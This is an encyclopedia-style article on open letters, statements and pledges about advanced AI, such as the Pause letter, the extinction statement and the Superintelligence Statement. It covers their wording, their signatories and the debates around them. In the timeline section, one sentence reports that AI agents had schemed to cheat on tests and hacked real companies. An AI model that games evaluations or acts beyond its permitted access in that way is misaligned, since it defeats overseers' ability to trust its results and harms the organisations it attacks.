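# Open Letters and Public Pledges on Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence

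## What open letters and pledges about advanced AI are

Open letters and public pledges on artificial general intelligence are documents in which researchers, companies, officials and private citizens declare how people should build, slow down or stop advanced AI. They have appeared regularly since January 2015. The signers include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Nobel laureates and religious leaders, and the longest list has more than 130,000 signatures. Most of these documents require only a signature, but a few contain promises, a difference that matters when judging whether a document worked.

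Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though people set the boundary in different places. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines AGI in its Charter (a short list of the company's principles) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". By that definition, a system that only equalled people would not be AGI, nor would one that outperformed them only at tasks with no economic value. The term has also mattered commercially, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft long contained a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI arrived. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), who traced the clause's wording over the years, wrote that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

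Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all intellectual tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines it in nearly the same way. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on the risks of powerful technology and has organised many of the best-known letters. A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind in 2026. Because the most capable models change over time, a promise about "frontier models" covers different systems from one year to the next.

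### Four kinds of document

Organisers choose fairly freely whether to call their texts letters, statements, declarations, principles or calls, so it is more useful to look at what the signer does.

An open letter is a published request in which signers ask a named party to act. The standard AI example is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), usually known as the Pause letter. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the labs would not. Readers can check whether the addressees complied. By September 2023, six months after the letter's date of 22 March, no leading lab had announced a halt. A letter can still shift opinion or prompt legislation if its addressees don't comply, and it can appear to succeed when they would have acted anyway.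 It is therefore usually hard to judge an open letter's effect, because doing so requires estimating what would have happened without it.

A statement declares what its signatories believe or want, without promising anything about their own conduct. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released its one-sentence extinction statement on 30 May 2023 (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The statement names the risk of human extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed it, and their companies went on building more capable systems. This broke no promise, because the statement contains none, though readers may still find it odd or worse. A statement can let people know who believes what. The Future of Life Institute says its superintelligence statement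 is meant to create common knowledge (a fact that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on) of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A fair test of such a statement is whether the people who matter learned what its signatories believe, and whether that changed anything they did.

A pledge is a public promise by a person or organisation about its own future conduct. The campaign against autonomous weapons produced both a pledge and an open letter. IIIM, an AI research institute in Iceland, has an ethics policy under which it will take no military grants and no project aimed at AI-controlled weapons. IIIM also cites the 2015 open letter in which Stephen Hawking and some 20,000 others asked for an international ban on such weapons. Somebody who signed that letter and then took a military grant might look inconsistent, but IIIM would be breaking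 a promise if it took one, and anyone with access to its accounts could show that. The pledge is easier to check than the letter but reaches less far, because one small institute can keep its promise for decades without affecting any army.

A company commitment is a pledge made by an AI company, often at a government's request and with no legal penalty for breaking it. ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023) records that the White House obtained a set of these in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, followed on 12 September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains eight promises, which vary widely in how specific they are.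 The companies promise to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and an outsider can ask whether a test took place and who ran it. They also promise to "prioritize" research on risks to society, which a company could claim to have done at almost any level of spending. The officials who collected the commitments called them a bridge to government action, so another way to judge them is by whether any law followed.

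Some companies make commitments without a government prompting them. OpenAI's Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI first. The other project must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious", and a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The Charter names no outside party to judge whether these conditions are met, so years could pass without anyone being able to show whether OpenAI had kept or broken the promise. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, is a newer statement of OpenAI's principles, so readers have two documents to compare.

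Many documents fit more than one of these kinds. The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), all employees of frontier AI companies, call it a statement, but its central sentence is a request to the US government. A company's signature doesn't settle which kind a document is either. Four days before that statement appeared, 235 companies signed a letter in favour of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. According to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, Microsoft shepherded the letter, and its evident aim was to persuade the US government not to restrict such models. Although its signers were companies, the letter argues for a policy and so belongs with the open letters.

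### The genre before AI

*Research communication in the climate crisis*, a doctoral thesis at Lund University (Graminius, 2023), traces the open letter to the late eighteenth century, when newspapers and magazines were spreading. The most famous example is Émile Zola's "J'accuse" of 1898. Zola addressed it to the president of France but printed it in the daily *L'Aurore* to win public support for a Jewish artillery officer whom the army had falsely accused. Graminius notes that there are no figures to confirm the common claim that open letters have multiplied since then.

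Writers on AI see the Russell–Einstein Manifesto as the obvious precedent for open letters about the technology. The philosopher Bertrand Russell presented it in London on 9 July 1955, with the signatures of Albert Einstein and nine others. It warned that nuclear weapons endangered the human species and urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully. Two years later it led to the first Pugwash conference, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss disarmament.

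The most careful definition of an open letter comes from *Open Letters in Closed Societies* (De Baets, 2024), a historian's study of 106 open letters about the writing of history, written in 39 countries between 1945 and 2023. It defines an open letter as an unauthorised public statement in the form of a letter. The writers address people in power or their own colleagues, but always expect the public to read the letter too, as "a silent reader in the background". This definition fits the Pause letter well but not the White House commitments, which the government requested and announced itself. That is a good reason to treat company commitments separately.

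One of De Baets's cases shows what the silent reader adds. The Czechoslovak historian Vilém Prečan lost his post after the Soviet-led invasion of 1968. From 1969 on he wrote privately to Gustáv Husák, the head of the Communist Party, about the phone taps, the interrogations and the confiscated papers. Husák knew Prečan and had once praised a book of his in a review, but he never answered. In July 1975 Prečan instead wrote an open letter to the historians about to gather for a congress in San Francisco. The stakes were far higher than in most AI letters, since Czechoslovak historians who signed the human rights manifesto Charter 77 risked dismissal.

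De Baets also found that the neighbouring genres (declarations, manifestos, petitions, memoranda) overlap and that their labels follow no firm conventions. He cared more about whether a text was open than whether it was a letter. The same applies to AI, where hardly any of the well-known texts begin with "Dear".

### How researchers draft an open letter

Very few scholars have studied how open letters are created. The best evidence comes from letters about climate change. In *Conflating scholarly and science communication practices*, Graminius (2020) examined nine letters that European academics published in 2018 and 2019, and interviewed 13 of the people who had started or helped write them. Each letter had between 98 and 20,000 signatories.

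The interviewees described a process much like producing a journal article. Colleagues reviewed drafts before publication, with authors and reviewers known to each other, and some interviewees called it one of the most rigorous reviews they had been through. Others had not thought of it as review until the interview, because they routinely showed their texts to colleagues. Collecting signatures put researchers in touch with like-minded people and raised expectations of further joint work, although some signers only wanted to promote the message and felt no connection to the other signers. Several initiators were annoyed that a letter, unlike a paper, did not count towards promotion.

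In several cases the initiators made the text vaguer, or brought it into line with more conservative views on climate solutions, to satisfy reviewers and supporters. Graminius cites a complaint that open letters air "half-informed opinions" and draw their force from signatures instead of facts. The charge of half-informed opinions looks unfair to these letters, since people who knew the subject had reviewed them. The charge about signatures has some merit, because the drafters did make the text less precise to win support.

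Graminius's study is small. It reports peer review for all nine letters, but interview requests for three went unanswered, so the interviews can support this claim for six at most. The interviewees were also describing their own diligence. The letters came mostly from web searches, which favour those that newspapers had already covered.

A second round of interviews with people who had started open letters on climate brought the total to 20, covering 12 letters. *Open Letters and Climate Communication* (Graminius, 2023) lists 14 natural scientists, three social scientists and three humanities scholars, ranging from postdoctoral researchers to two vice-chancellors. Most had spoken publicly on climate before but had never launched an open letter. Frustration was common among them. One interviewee, who had felt obliged to speak for an institution at a conference, said the group members had written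 their letter mostly for themselves, to feel that they had tried their hardest.

This carries over only partly to AI, because Graminius left out letters by non-governmental organisations, and such organisations start many of the AI letters. Something similar to the trimming did happen with the Asilomar Principles, a list of 23 principles for AI research and policy. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) recounts that the organisers compiled a long list of people's views and tried to distil it into principles.

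### Timeline

- January 2015: AI scientists call for research on making AI do what people want, in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).
- January 2017: a conference in California produces the 23 principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017).
- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the Pause letter.
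- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the extinction statement.
- July and September 2023: fifteen companies, in two rounds, make voluntary commitments to the White House.
- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promise to publish safety frameworks, policies on which dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them.
- October 2025: the Future of Life Institute publishes the Superintelligence Statement, calling for a conditional ban.
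- January 2026: a meeting in New Orleans gives its date to the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of principles for keeping people in charge of AI.
- July 2026: employees of frontier AI companies publish *Pacing the Frontier*.

The institute's own page dates the first letter 28 October 2015, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge centre that studies existential risks, announced it on 11 January with over 70 signers. The New Orleans declaration did not reach the newspapers until March.

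The Future of Life Institute organised five of these ten documents. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House dismiss the institute's work as doomerism that would slow innovation and give China the lead in AI. The institute was also running an $8 million advertising campaign in five US states when it released the declaration. Five letters from one organiser are weaker evidence of spreading concern than five that started independently, though none of this shows that the signers were insincere.

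By the summer of 2026 the organisers had become more varied. CMS's *We Must Act Now* (2026) summarises a text of 13 July in which more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments to prepare for economic upheaval. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the companies' letter on open-weight models followed on 24 July and the employees' statement, whose signers included senior executives, on 28 July. Legislators followed on 3 September with the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), in which the lead sponsors of three state laws responded to reports that AI agents had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies.

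## How the texts are worded

A specific demand in an open letter lets readers check later whether it was met, but it also gives some people a reason not to sign. The climate researchers Graminius interviewed made their letters vaguer to keep supporters, and people drafting texts about AI have faced the same choice.

### Specific demands and long lists

Adding demands to a letter can quickly shorten its list of signatories. Suppose that each demand is acceptable to 80% of the experts invited to sign, that an expert signs only if every demand is acceptable, and that whether an expert accepts one demand is independent of whether they accept the others. Then 80% would sign a letter with one demand, 33% (0.8⁵) would sign one with five, and 11% would sign one with ten. For half the experts to sign a letter with ten demands, each demand would need to be acceptable to about 93% of them.

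Real losses are probably smaller. People who like one safety measure tend to like others, and if the same 200 experts objected to every demand, a letter with ten demands would still keep the other 800. People also sign texts they partly disagree with. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that not all signers of the Pause letter agreed with it completely, and said that was OK.

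The organisers of the 22-word extinction statement nevertheless reasoned much as in the example. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message" (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). On the example's invented numbers, thirty demands would leave about one expert in 800. Hendrycks also worried that with a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*).

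In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, Ishual and colleagues describe circulating a brief statement in favour of a ban among people who had done AI safety research, mostly outside the leading companies. Some agreed with the statement but declined to sign because they found a term ambiguous, wanted their own concern included, or wanted a mechanism for lifting the ban. Meeting such objections takes a lot of work, because after every change the organisers must ask everyone who has already signed whether they still agree. One reader commented that organisers should ask the researchers they most want as signatories what they would be willing to sign before writing the text.

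Some people wanted their own concern included, which suggests that a demand can attract signers as well as repel them. The Superintelligence Statement asks for much more than the extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety organised. Yet the Center's own *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the newer statement's signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, including religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. A ban presumably appeals to some people who are not moved by a sentence about extinction. An organiser therefore needs to know which people a demand will drive away, and whether the letter can do without them.

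In the blog post *Open letter*, Heskes, a professor of data science, argues that cautious phrasing can attract more signatures. The example given is the slogan "Against the uncritical adoption of AI", which hardly anyone could oppose. Forceful language about Palestine attracted fewer signatures at Heskes's university, but still got the writers a meeting with the whole executive board and all the deans. This is one vice-dean's impression, not based on a count, but it suggests that a letter with fewer signatures can still get a hearing.

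### What the four texts ask for

Three of the best-known texts are the Pause letter, the extinction statement and the Superintelligence Statement. *Build AI for a Better Future* contrasts with them because it came from the industry. The venture capitalist Ron Conway and the investment firm SV Angel released it on 4 March 2024, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed it. Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI was "excited for the spirit of this letter".

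| Text | Who should act | What they should do | By when | How anyone could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter | All AI labs, and governments if the labs don't | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Immediately | The halt should be public and verifiable, but the letter contains no measure of power and names no verifier |
| Extinction statement | Nobody named | Make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | No date | No test |
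| Superintelligence Statement | Nobody named, though only governments can prohibit things | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold | No date | A law exists or it doesn't, but nobody has the job of judging the conditions |
| *Build AI for a Better Future* | "Everyone" | Build, deploy and use AI to improve people's lives | No date | No test |

The Pause letter comes closest to an instruction. Its weak point is the phrase "more powerful than GPT-4", since a lab could have trained a new model and denied that it was more powerful. In its FAQs, published nine days after the letter's date, the Future of Life Institute said that the amount of computation in a training run is a good proxy for power and that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. Altman's complaint that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need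 the pause" was fair on this point.

The letter also calls for much more than a pause. It says labs and independent experts should use the six months to write shared safety protocols, and developers should help governments set up at least seven other measures, including new regulators, watermarking, liability for harm and institutions that can cope with economic disruption. The Future of Life Institute conceded in the FAQs that this would take longer than six months. The protocols should make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the institute cites as precedent the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which require that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The OECD's standard is weaker because it allows reasonable risks, so a developer could easily meet it without showing that a system is safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

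A specific demand can also cause problems years later. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that people have used the Pause letter "as a club" against anyone worried about advanced AI, as though they had all wanted that pause. Mowshowitz declined to sign the letter but was glad at the time that it existed, and now considers that a mistake.

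The extinction statement contains nothing that critics could use in this way. The subject of its only sentence is "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", which leaves open who should do the mitigating. A "global priority" could mean a treaty, a research budget, or a regular place on the agenda of summits. "Alongside" can mean that AI deserves as much effort as pandemics and nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. The Center for AI Safety chose the stronger sense in its press release, with a headline that put the risk itself "on Scale with Nuclear War". Someone who thinks AI is a tenth as dangerous as nuclear war could honestly sign the sentence but not the headline.

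The statement's brevity helped win over the heads of the companies. Altman had criticized the Pause letter for too little nuance, but he signed this sentence, which had even less. Meyer suspects that the lack of detail attracted them, because the sentence plays up the technology's power without limiting what AI leaders can do later. Some people still rejected it. The linguist Emily Bender wanted attention on the real harms that companies were already doing, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, had not signed by the day of its release.

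The Superintelligence Statement, which Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October 2025, falls between those two texts. Its prohibition should last until two conditions hold. First, scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably". Second, there must be strong buy-in from the public. The word "will" makes the first condition partly a forecast about how companies behave, because scientists can agree that a method of control works without agreeing that developers will use it properly. The institute published a poll with the statement in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo. Supporters and opponents could easily disagree about whether the reverse of those figures would count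 as strong buy-in.

Even the definition of what should be prohibited varies. The Future of Life Institute introduces the statement with a note about AI that can outdo all humans "on essentially all cognitive tasks", but its own press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most cognitive tasks". An AI that outdid everyone at 60% of such tasks would be a superintelligence only under the second wording. Few signers will have cared about the difference, but a legislator would have to choose one of the definitions.

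*Build AI for a Better Future* ends with an apparent pledge that its signers are "committed to building AI that will contribute to a better future for humanity". Any contribution, however small, would satisfy this wording, so it is hard to see how a company could break the promise. In *Open letter promising better AI for the future lacks action*, Chirag Shah, a professor of information science, told TechTarget that the text was "a nothing letter" without any commitment. Michael Bennett, an adviser on AI law, told the same outlet that the letter had no regulatory force but could become a catalyst, perhaps as part of a wider industry strategy.

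Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told VentureBeat that earlier open letters in the technology industry came from workers demanding changes from their employers, whereas in this one employers addressed everyone else while "disavowing their own power to simply make these changes". The wording supports her criticism, because the letter makes it "our collective responsibility" to maximise the benefits of AI and mitigate the risks, without distinguishing OpenAI's responsibility from that of a teacher who uses ChatGPT to write a quiz.

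The texts are worded so loosely that they seldom conflict. For example, the musician will.i.am is listed as a signatory of one text that calls on everyone to build AI and another that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and nothing in either makes it inconsistent to sign both.

### Borrowed authority and missing agents

All these texts rely on their signatories' standing, and the organisers' press releases put the famous names first. The Pause letter also appeals to authority in its argument. It cites the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar Principles, which the Future of Life Institute had itself organised. It then quotes OpenAI's remark that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems. OpenAI gave no date, but the letter replies: "We agree. That point is now."

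Borrowing from other work can backfire. The first footnote, meant to show that extensive research supports the warning, cites a paper on the dangers of large language models co-written by Bender, who did not welcome the letter. Paul reports in *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* that Bender and the philosopher Émile Torres wanted regulation because of what AI was doing to living people. Torres objected that the letter "says nothing about social justice" and doesn't mention harm already done, such as the poverty-level wages of Kenyan contractors who had reviewed graphic material to improve ChatGPT. The institute replied in the FAQs that it was also deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power. The letter mentions propaganda and lost jobs, but not bias or low pay.

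The texts rely heavily on comparisons to make their case. The extinction statement puts AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and SV Angel puts it beside the printing press, the combustion engine, electricity and the Internet. A reader who accepts either comparison has nearly accepted the conclusion, because people guard against nuclear war and want everyone to have electricity. Neither text explains its choice. The Pause letter does slightly better because it makes a historical claim that readers can dispute, that society has halted dangerous technologies before. A footnote lists examples, including human cloning and gain-of-function research. Bernoff disputes the claim in *Don't be fooled. The call to pause AI research is purely symbolic*, arguing that governments could control cloning fairly easily because it promised little profit and needed a small number of experts, while AI has thousands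 of practitioners and a great deal of money behind it.

The texts also differ in urgency. The Pause letter describes labs as in an "out-of-control race" and calls on them to pause "immediately", while the industry's letter, published within a year of it, says "AI is still early".

The Pause letter's best-known passage consists of four questions, each beginning "Should we". One is whether to "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones", and the last is whether to risk losing control of our civilisation. Hardly anybody would answer yes, but the questions don't address the objections of the letter's opponents, who thought the risk was small or that a pause would do nothing to reduce it.

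Bernoff, a business writer who critiques corporate prose line by line, objects most to verbs with no agent. Advanced AI "should be planned for and managed", decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", and research "should be refocused", but none of these phrases identifies who should act. Bernoff points out that nobody had delegated anything to the technology leaders, who make the decisions because no law stops them. The criticism is right about those sentences but doesn't apply to the letter's main demand, which is addressed to "all AI labs". Bernoff also found the paragraph about safety protocols clear and called the list of governance measures the most useful part. The missing agents may have helped the letter attract signatures, since fewer people have a reason to refuse a sentence that assigns no one a duty.

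### Three meanings of "beneficial"

The adjective "beneficial" is even broader. Nobody campaigns for harmful AGI, so people with incompatible plans can all use the word sincerely.

Ben Goertzel, who heads the AI company SingularityNET and did much to popularise the term AGI, wants beneficial AGI to be built quickly, with safeguards against its dangers, and decentralised so that no government or small group of companies controls its development. He presented this programme at a gathering in Panama City, described in *From AGI to BGI* (Wood and Angelica, 2024), where the organisers adopted the name "beneficial general intelligence". Wood advises SingularityNET, so the account is friendly, but it reports that participants liked the words "defend" and "decentralize" and that many were unsure what they implied. The gathering took an unusually broad view of who should benefit, seeking good outcomes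 for humanity and for other sentient beings, including ones that might come into existence as AGI develops.

OpenAI's Charter uses "beneficial" differently. OpenAI intends to build safe and beneficial AGI itself if it can, inside a company that decides what to release and when. People who accept that someone will build AGI still disagree about what would make it good. A draft of *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, the OpenAI text quoted in the Pause letter, said that AGI should be "an amplifier of human will". *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond* objects that giving everybody more power at once is not a good way to create a wonderful future, just as spoiling a child is not a good way to raise one. It would instead support an amplifier of "all the best parts of humanity", which would require someone to decide which parts are the best.

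The Future of Life Institute also wrote in its FAQs that it wants AI and AGI to be "beneficial for humanity". In the Superintelligence Statement, this has come to mean that nobody should build the most powerful systems until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Signers differ about what should follow. Hardin quotes Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, on what scientists must work out "to safely advance toward superintelligence". The same page gives the actor Stephen Fry's view that there is no need to pursue superintelligence at all.

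Suppose a company has trained a model that may be close to AGI and could let anyone download it. Goertzel would consider it dangerous to keep the model inside the company. A company that follows the second reading would keep the model on its own servers and test it. Those who hold the third view would object that the company had trained it before anyone could show it was safe. All of them could sign the same letter in favour of beneficial AGI. Something close to this happened in March 2024, when OpenAI, which sells access to its models, signed the same letter as Mistral AI, which described itself there as the maker of "the most capable open LLMs".

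### What a ban on superintelligence would require

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the US government's AI Action Plan, made the most developed argument about vagueness when he called the Superintelligence Statement counterproductive and silly. Ball argued that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign", and that people could sign this one comfortably only because it left out how a ban would work.

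Ball explained the reasoning in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, on *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball argued that a law banning superintelligence would have to define it. The definition might well cover an AI that had solved the outstanding problems of mathematics, sped up science, including AI research, and reasoned about law better than any lawyer. Ball expected such a system by about 2030, without the dangers Tegmark feared. In practice, Ball argued, legislators would end up banning whichever model came two generations after the current one. Ball also argued that researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it, so the law would have to license some group to do that. That group would have a monopoly, possibly a worldwide one run by governments, which Ball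 thought dangerous in itself. Ball also doubted that countries would cooperate, as this arrangement would require.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, had briefly answered this sort of objection when he signed the statement. He said the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and would merely require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think might cause human extinction. On this reading, the statement resembles the rules for medicines, which a company may sell once it has shown that they are safe enough. That policy is sensible, but the reading is incomplete. The statement uses the word "prohibition", and its second condition would keep the prohibition in place until the public was satisfied, even if every scientist already was.

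Mowshowitz, who signed, replied to Ball that if people may not call for a prohibition without a plan for enforcing it, then its opponents should have to defend their own policy, which is to build superintelligence shortly after it becomes possible. That "does not feel like a nice policy to sign" either. Mowshowitz also rejected the idea that the only alternative to a race is a world body with unchecked power. Mowshowitz reads the statement narrowly, as forbidding only actions that have a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence under anything like present conditions. If superintelligence is many years away, as most of the loudest critics say, a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years.

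This last point is strong against Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who called the text a "Stop AI" letter and also doubted that AGI would arrive soon. It is weaker against Ball, who expected very capable systems soon and worried that a poorly written definition would cover them. Mowshowitz's reading also doesn't specify who would estimate the "substantial chance", and a regulator with that job would have much of the discretion that Ball feared.

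The blogger Scott Alexander defended statements of values that come without a plan, arguing that plans can follow once it is clear that people care. Ball partly agreed, writing that a text that simply said "we shouldn't do this ever" would have drawn no protest. Ball objected to waiting "until proven safe" because it was unclear how existing research could continue under that condition. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed and had assumed that the drafters included the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban as well. Some of the researchers who turned down Ishual and colleagues had wanted just such a way for a ban to end. The same clause can evidently attract some experts and put off others, so its effect on support is harder to predict than a fixed percentage suggests.

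Tegmark called the statement's vagueness "a feature". He argued that people demanded an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour", and that this demand created the political will for experts to settle the details. Ball replied that child labour is far easier to regulate. In the podcast debate, Tegmark also said that a law need not define superintelligence at all. Legislators could list the outcomes they won't accept, such as an AI that helps terrorists make bioweapons or overthrows the government, and companies would have to show that their systems were safe in those respects. His model was nuclear power, where he said a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building.

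Ball observed that this was a licensing regime and no longer a ban, and Tegmark accepted the description. The head of the organisation that published the statement therefore defends it as a milder policy than the word "prohibition" suggests. The podcast's host, who had signed the statement, also granted that the comparison with drug regulation supported Ball's point that it would be hard to turn the statement into good policy. Ball objected to licensing as well, arguing that aviation regulators check specific claims about turbines and other parts rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash, and that nobody yet knew what the equivalent claims for a general AI would be. Ball also expected established industries to use a licensing body to block useful systems, for instance because the systems would eliminate jobs.

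By then the two were arguing about narrower proposals than the text. Tegmark would have been happy to start with one light requirement, that a company make a good quantitative case before launch that its system won't overthrow the US government. Ball said that a statement about which guarantees AI labs should be able to give, and which tests would support them, would not have provoked the same reaction, but that signing it "would depend on the specifics".

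## What a list of signatures shows

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the Pause letter but "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, who spoke anonymously, had not read the whole text. Both cases appear in *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a course paper by two MIT students who asked early signatories why they had signed.

### Why people signed the Pause letter

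Struckman and Kupiec emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public, along with nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. Their 143 emails led to 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of these people had signed with much hope of a six-month pause, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. Most also did not share the apocalyptic outlook in parts of the letter. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected a pause, and did not want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher who signed the same letter, thought systems more powerful than GPT-4 were not safe to develop at all.

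The contributors all believed that companies were developing AI too fast. They hoped that saying so openly would influence developers, regulators or the public, but they disagreed about which would listen.

Some signatories wanted to make it easier for developers to justify caution. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, thought the companies were unlikely to pause, partly because none trusted the others to do the same. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, said the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". Perilli thought this naive, because people with a once-in-a-lifetime chance to deliver AGI would not let a group of researchers stop them.

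Other signatories were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, signed to draw attention to the risks, but said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." John Edwards, an emeritus professor at Aston Business School, also signed, but thought that governments generally understood technology only as a source of tax revenue.

The most widely shared hope was that the letter would reach the public. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but saw that its main signatories gave it a chance of public impact. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave as expected, would have been happy with more public attention to the risks even if the moratorium failed.

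It would therefore be mostly wrong to count these 37 people as supporters of a pause, but about right to count them as supporters of slower and more careful development. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that in deciding to sign he weighed up the text and found that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

The study is better evidence that signers' views differed than of how many signers held each view. Struckman and Kupiec point out that they heard only from people who had signed, which leaves out those who shared the worry but rejected the remedy. Three quarters of the people they emailed did not contribute, and signers with reservations may have been more eager than others to explain themselves. The paper was not peer-reviewed, though the interviewees approved how it presented their views.

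A larger study of a different text suggests that Vardi's case is extreme. In 2019, 854 scientists signed a commentary in *Nature* urging scientists to abandon "statistical significance", the conventional cut-off for deciding whether a result counts. For *Petitions in scientific argumentation*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2019) surveyed all of them and got 248 replies (29%). Of those who replied, only 15% agreed with every word, 78% agreed with most of it, and three people agreed with only a minority of it. About 17% had signed based on a summary. When asked what they had thought signing would achieve, 83% selected drawing attention to the argument and 31% selected making it more convincing.

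On a fairly narrow technical question, most signers broadly agreed with the text. The Pause letter covered far more topics, so it seems natural that its signers agreed with less of it.

### The missing denominator

Suppose 1,300 AI researchers sign a letter. They are 26% of the field if there are 5,000 AI researchers in the world, but only about 3% if there are 40,000. A reader can't tell which is true from the list of names, because it is the same in both cases.

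The number of AI researchers depends heavily on who counts as one. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London survey, counted 165,226 different people named on papers posted to a large online repository in four AI-related categories between January 2020 and February 2024. A group of 1,300 would be 0.8% of that total, which includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it. Counting only those who train frontier models would give a far smaller total, so a letter's organisers can make the same list of signatures look large or small by choosing which total to compare it with.

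Even if the total were right, 26% would only be the minimum level of support. The other 3,700 researchers may not have signed because they disagree with the letter, never saw it, or dislike signing things. Support could therefore be anywhere from 26% to 100%, or from 3% to 100% if there are 40,000 researchers. These ranges also assume that everyone who signed agrees with the letter, which Vardi's case gives reason to doubt. A list of names can show that a view has some serious supporters, which matters when opponents claim that no serious person holds it, but it can show that most experts hold the view only if more than half of them signed.

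Two letters about Covid-19 show that comparing signature counts can be misleading. According to Times Higher Education's *Are open letters an appropriate channel for scientific debate?* (2020), more than 6,900 scientists and health professionals had signed the John Snow Memorandum, which called for controlling the spread of the virus until vaccines or treatments arrived. The rival Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting the vulnerable while everyone else resumed normal life, had about seven times as many signatures, from more than 12,000 scientists and 36,000 medical practitioners. Yet Deepti Gurdasani, the memorandum's corresponding author, maintained that almost all scientists supported its position, and cited the agreement of the World Health Organization and more than 25 public health bodies. Whichever policy was right, the signature counts could not show which one most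 scientists supported.

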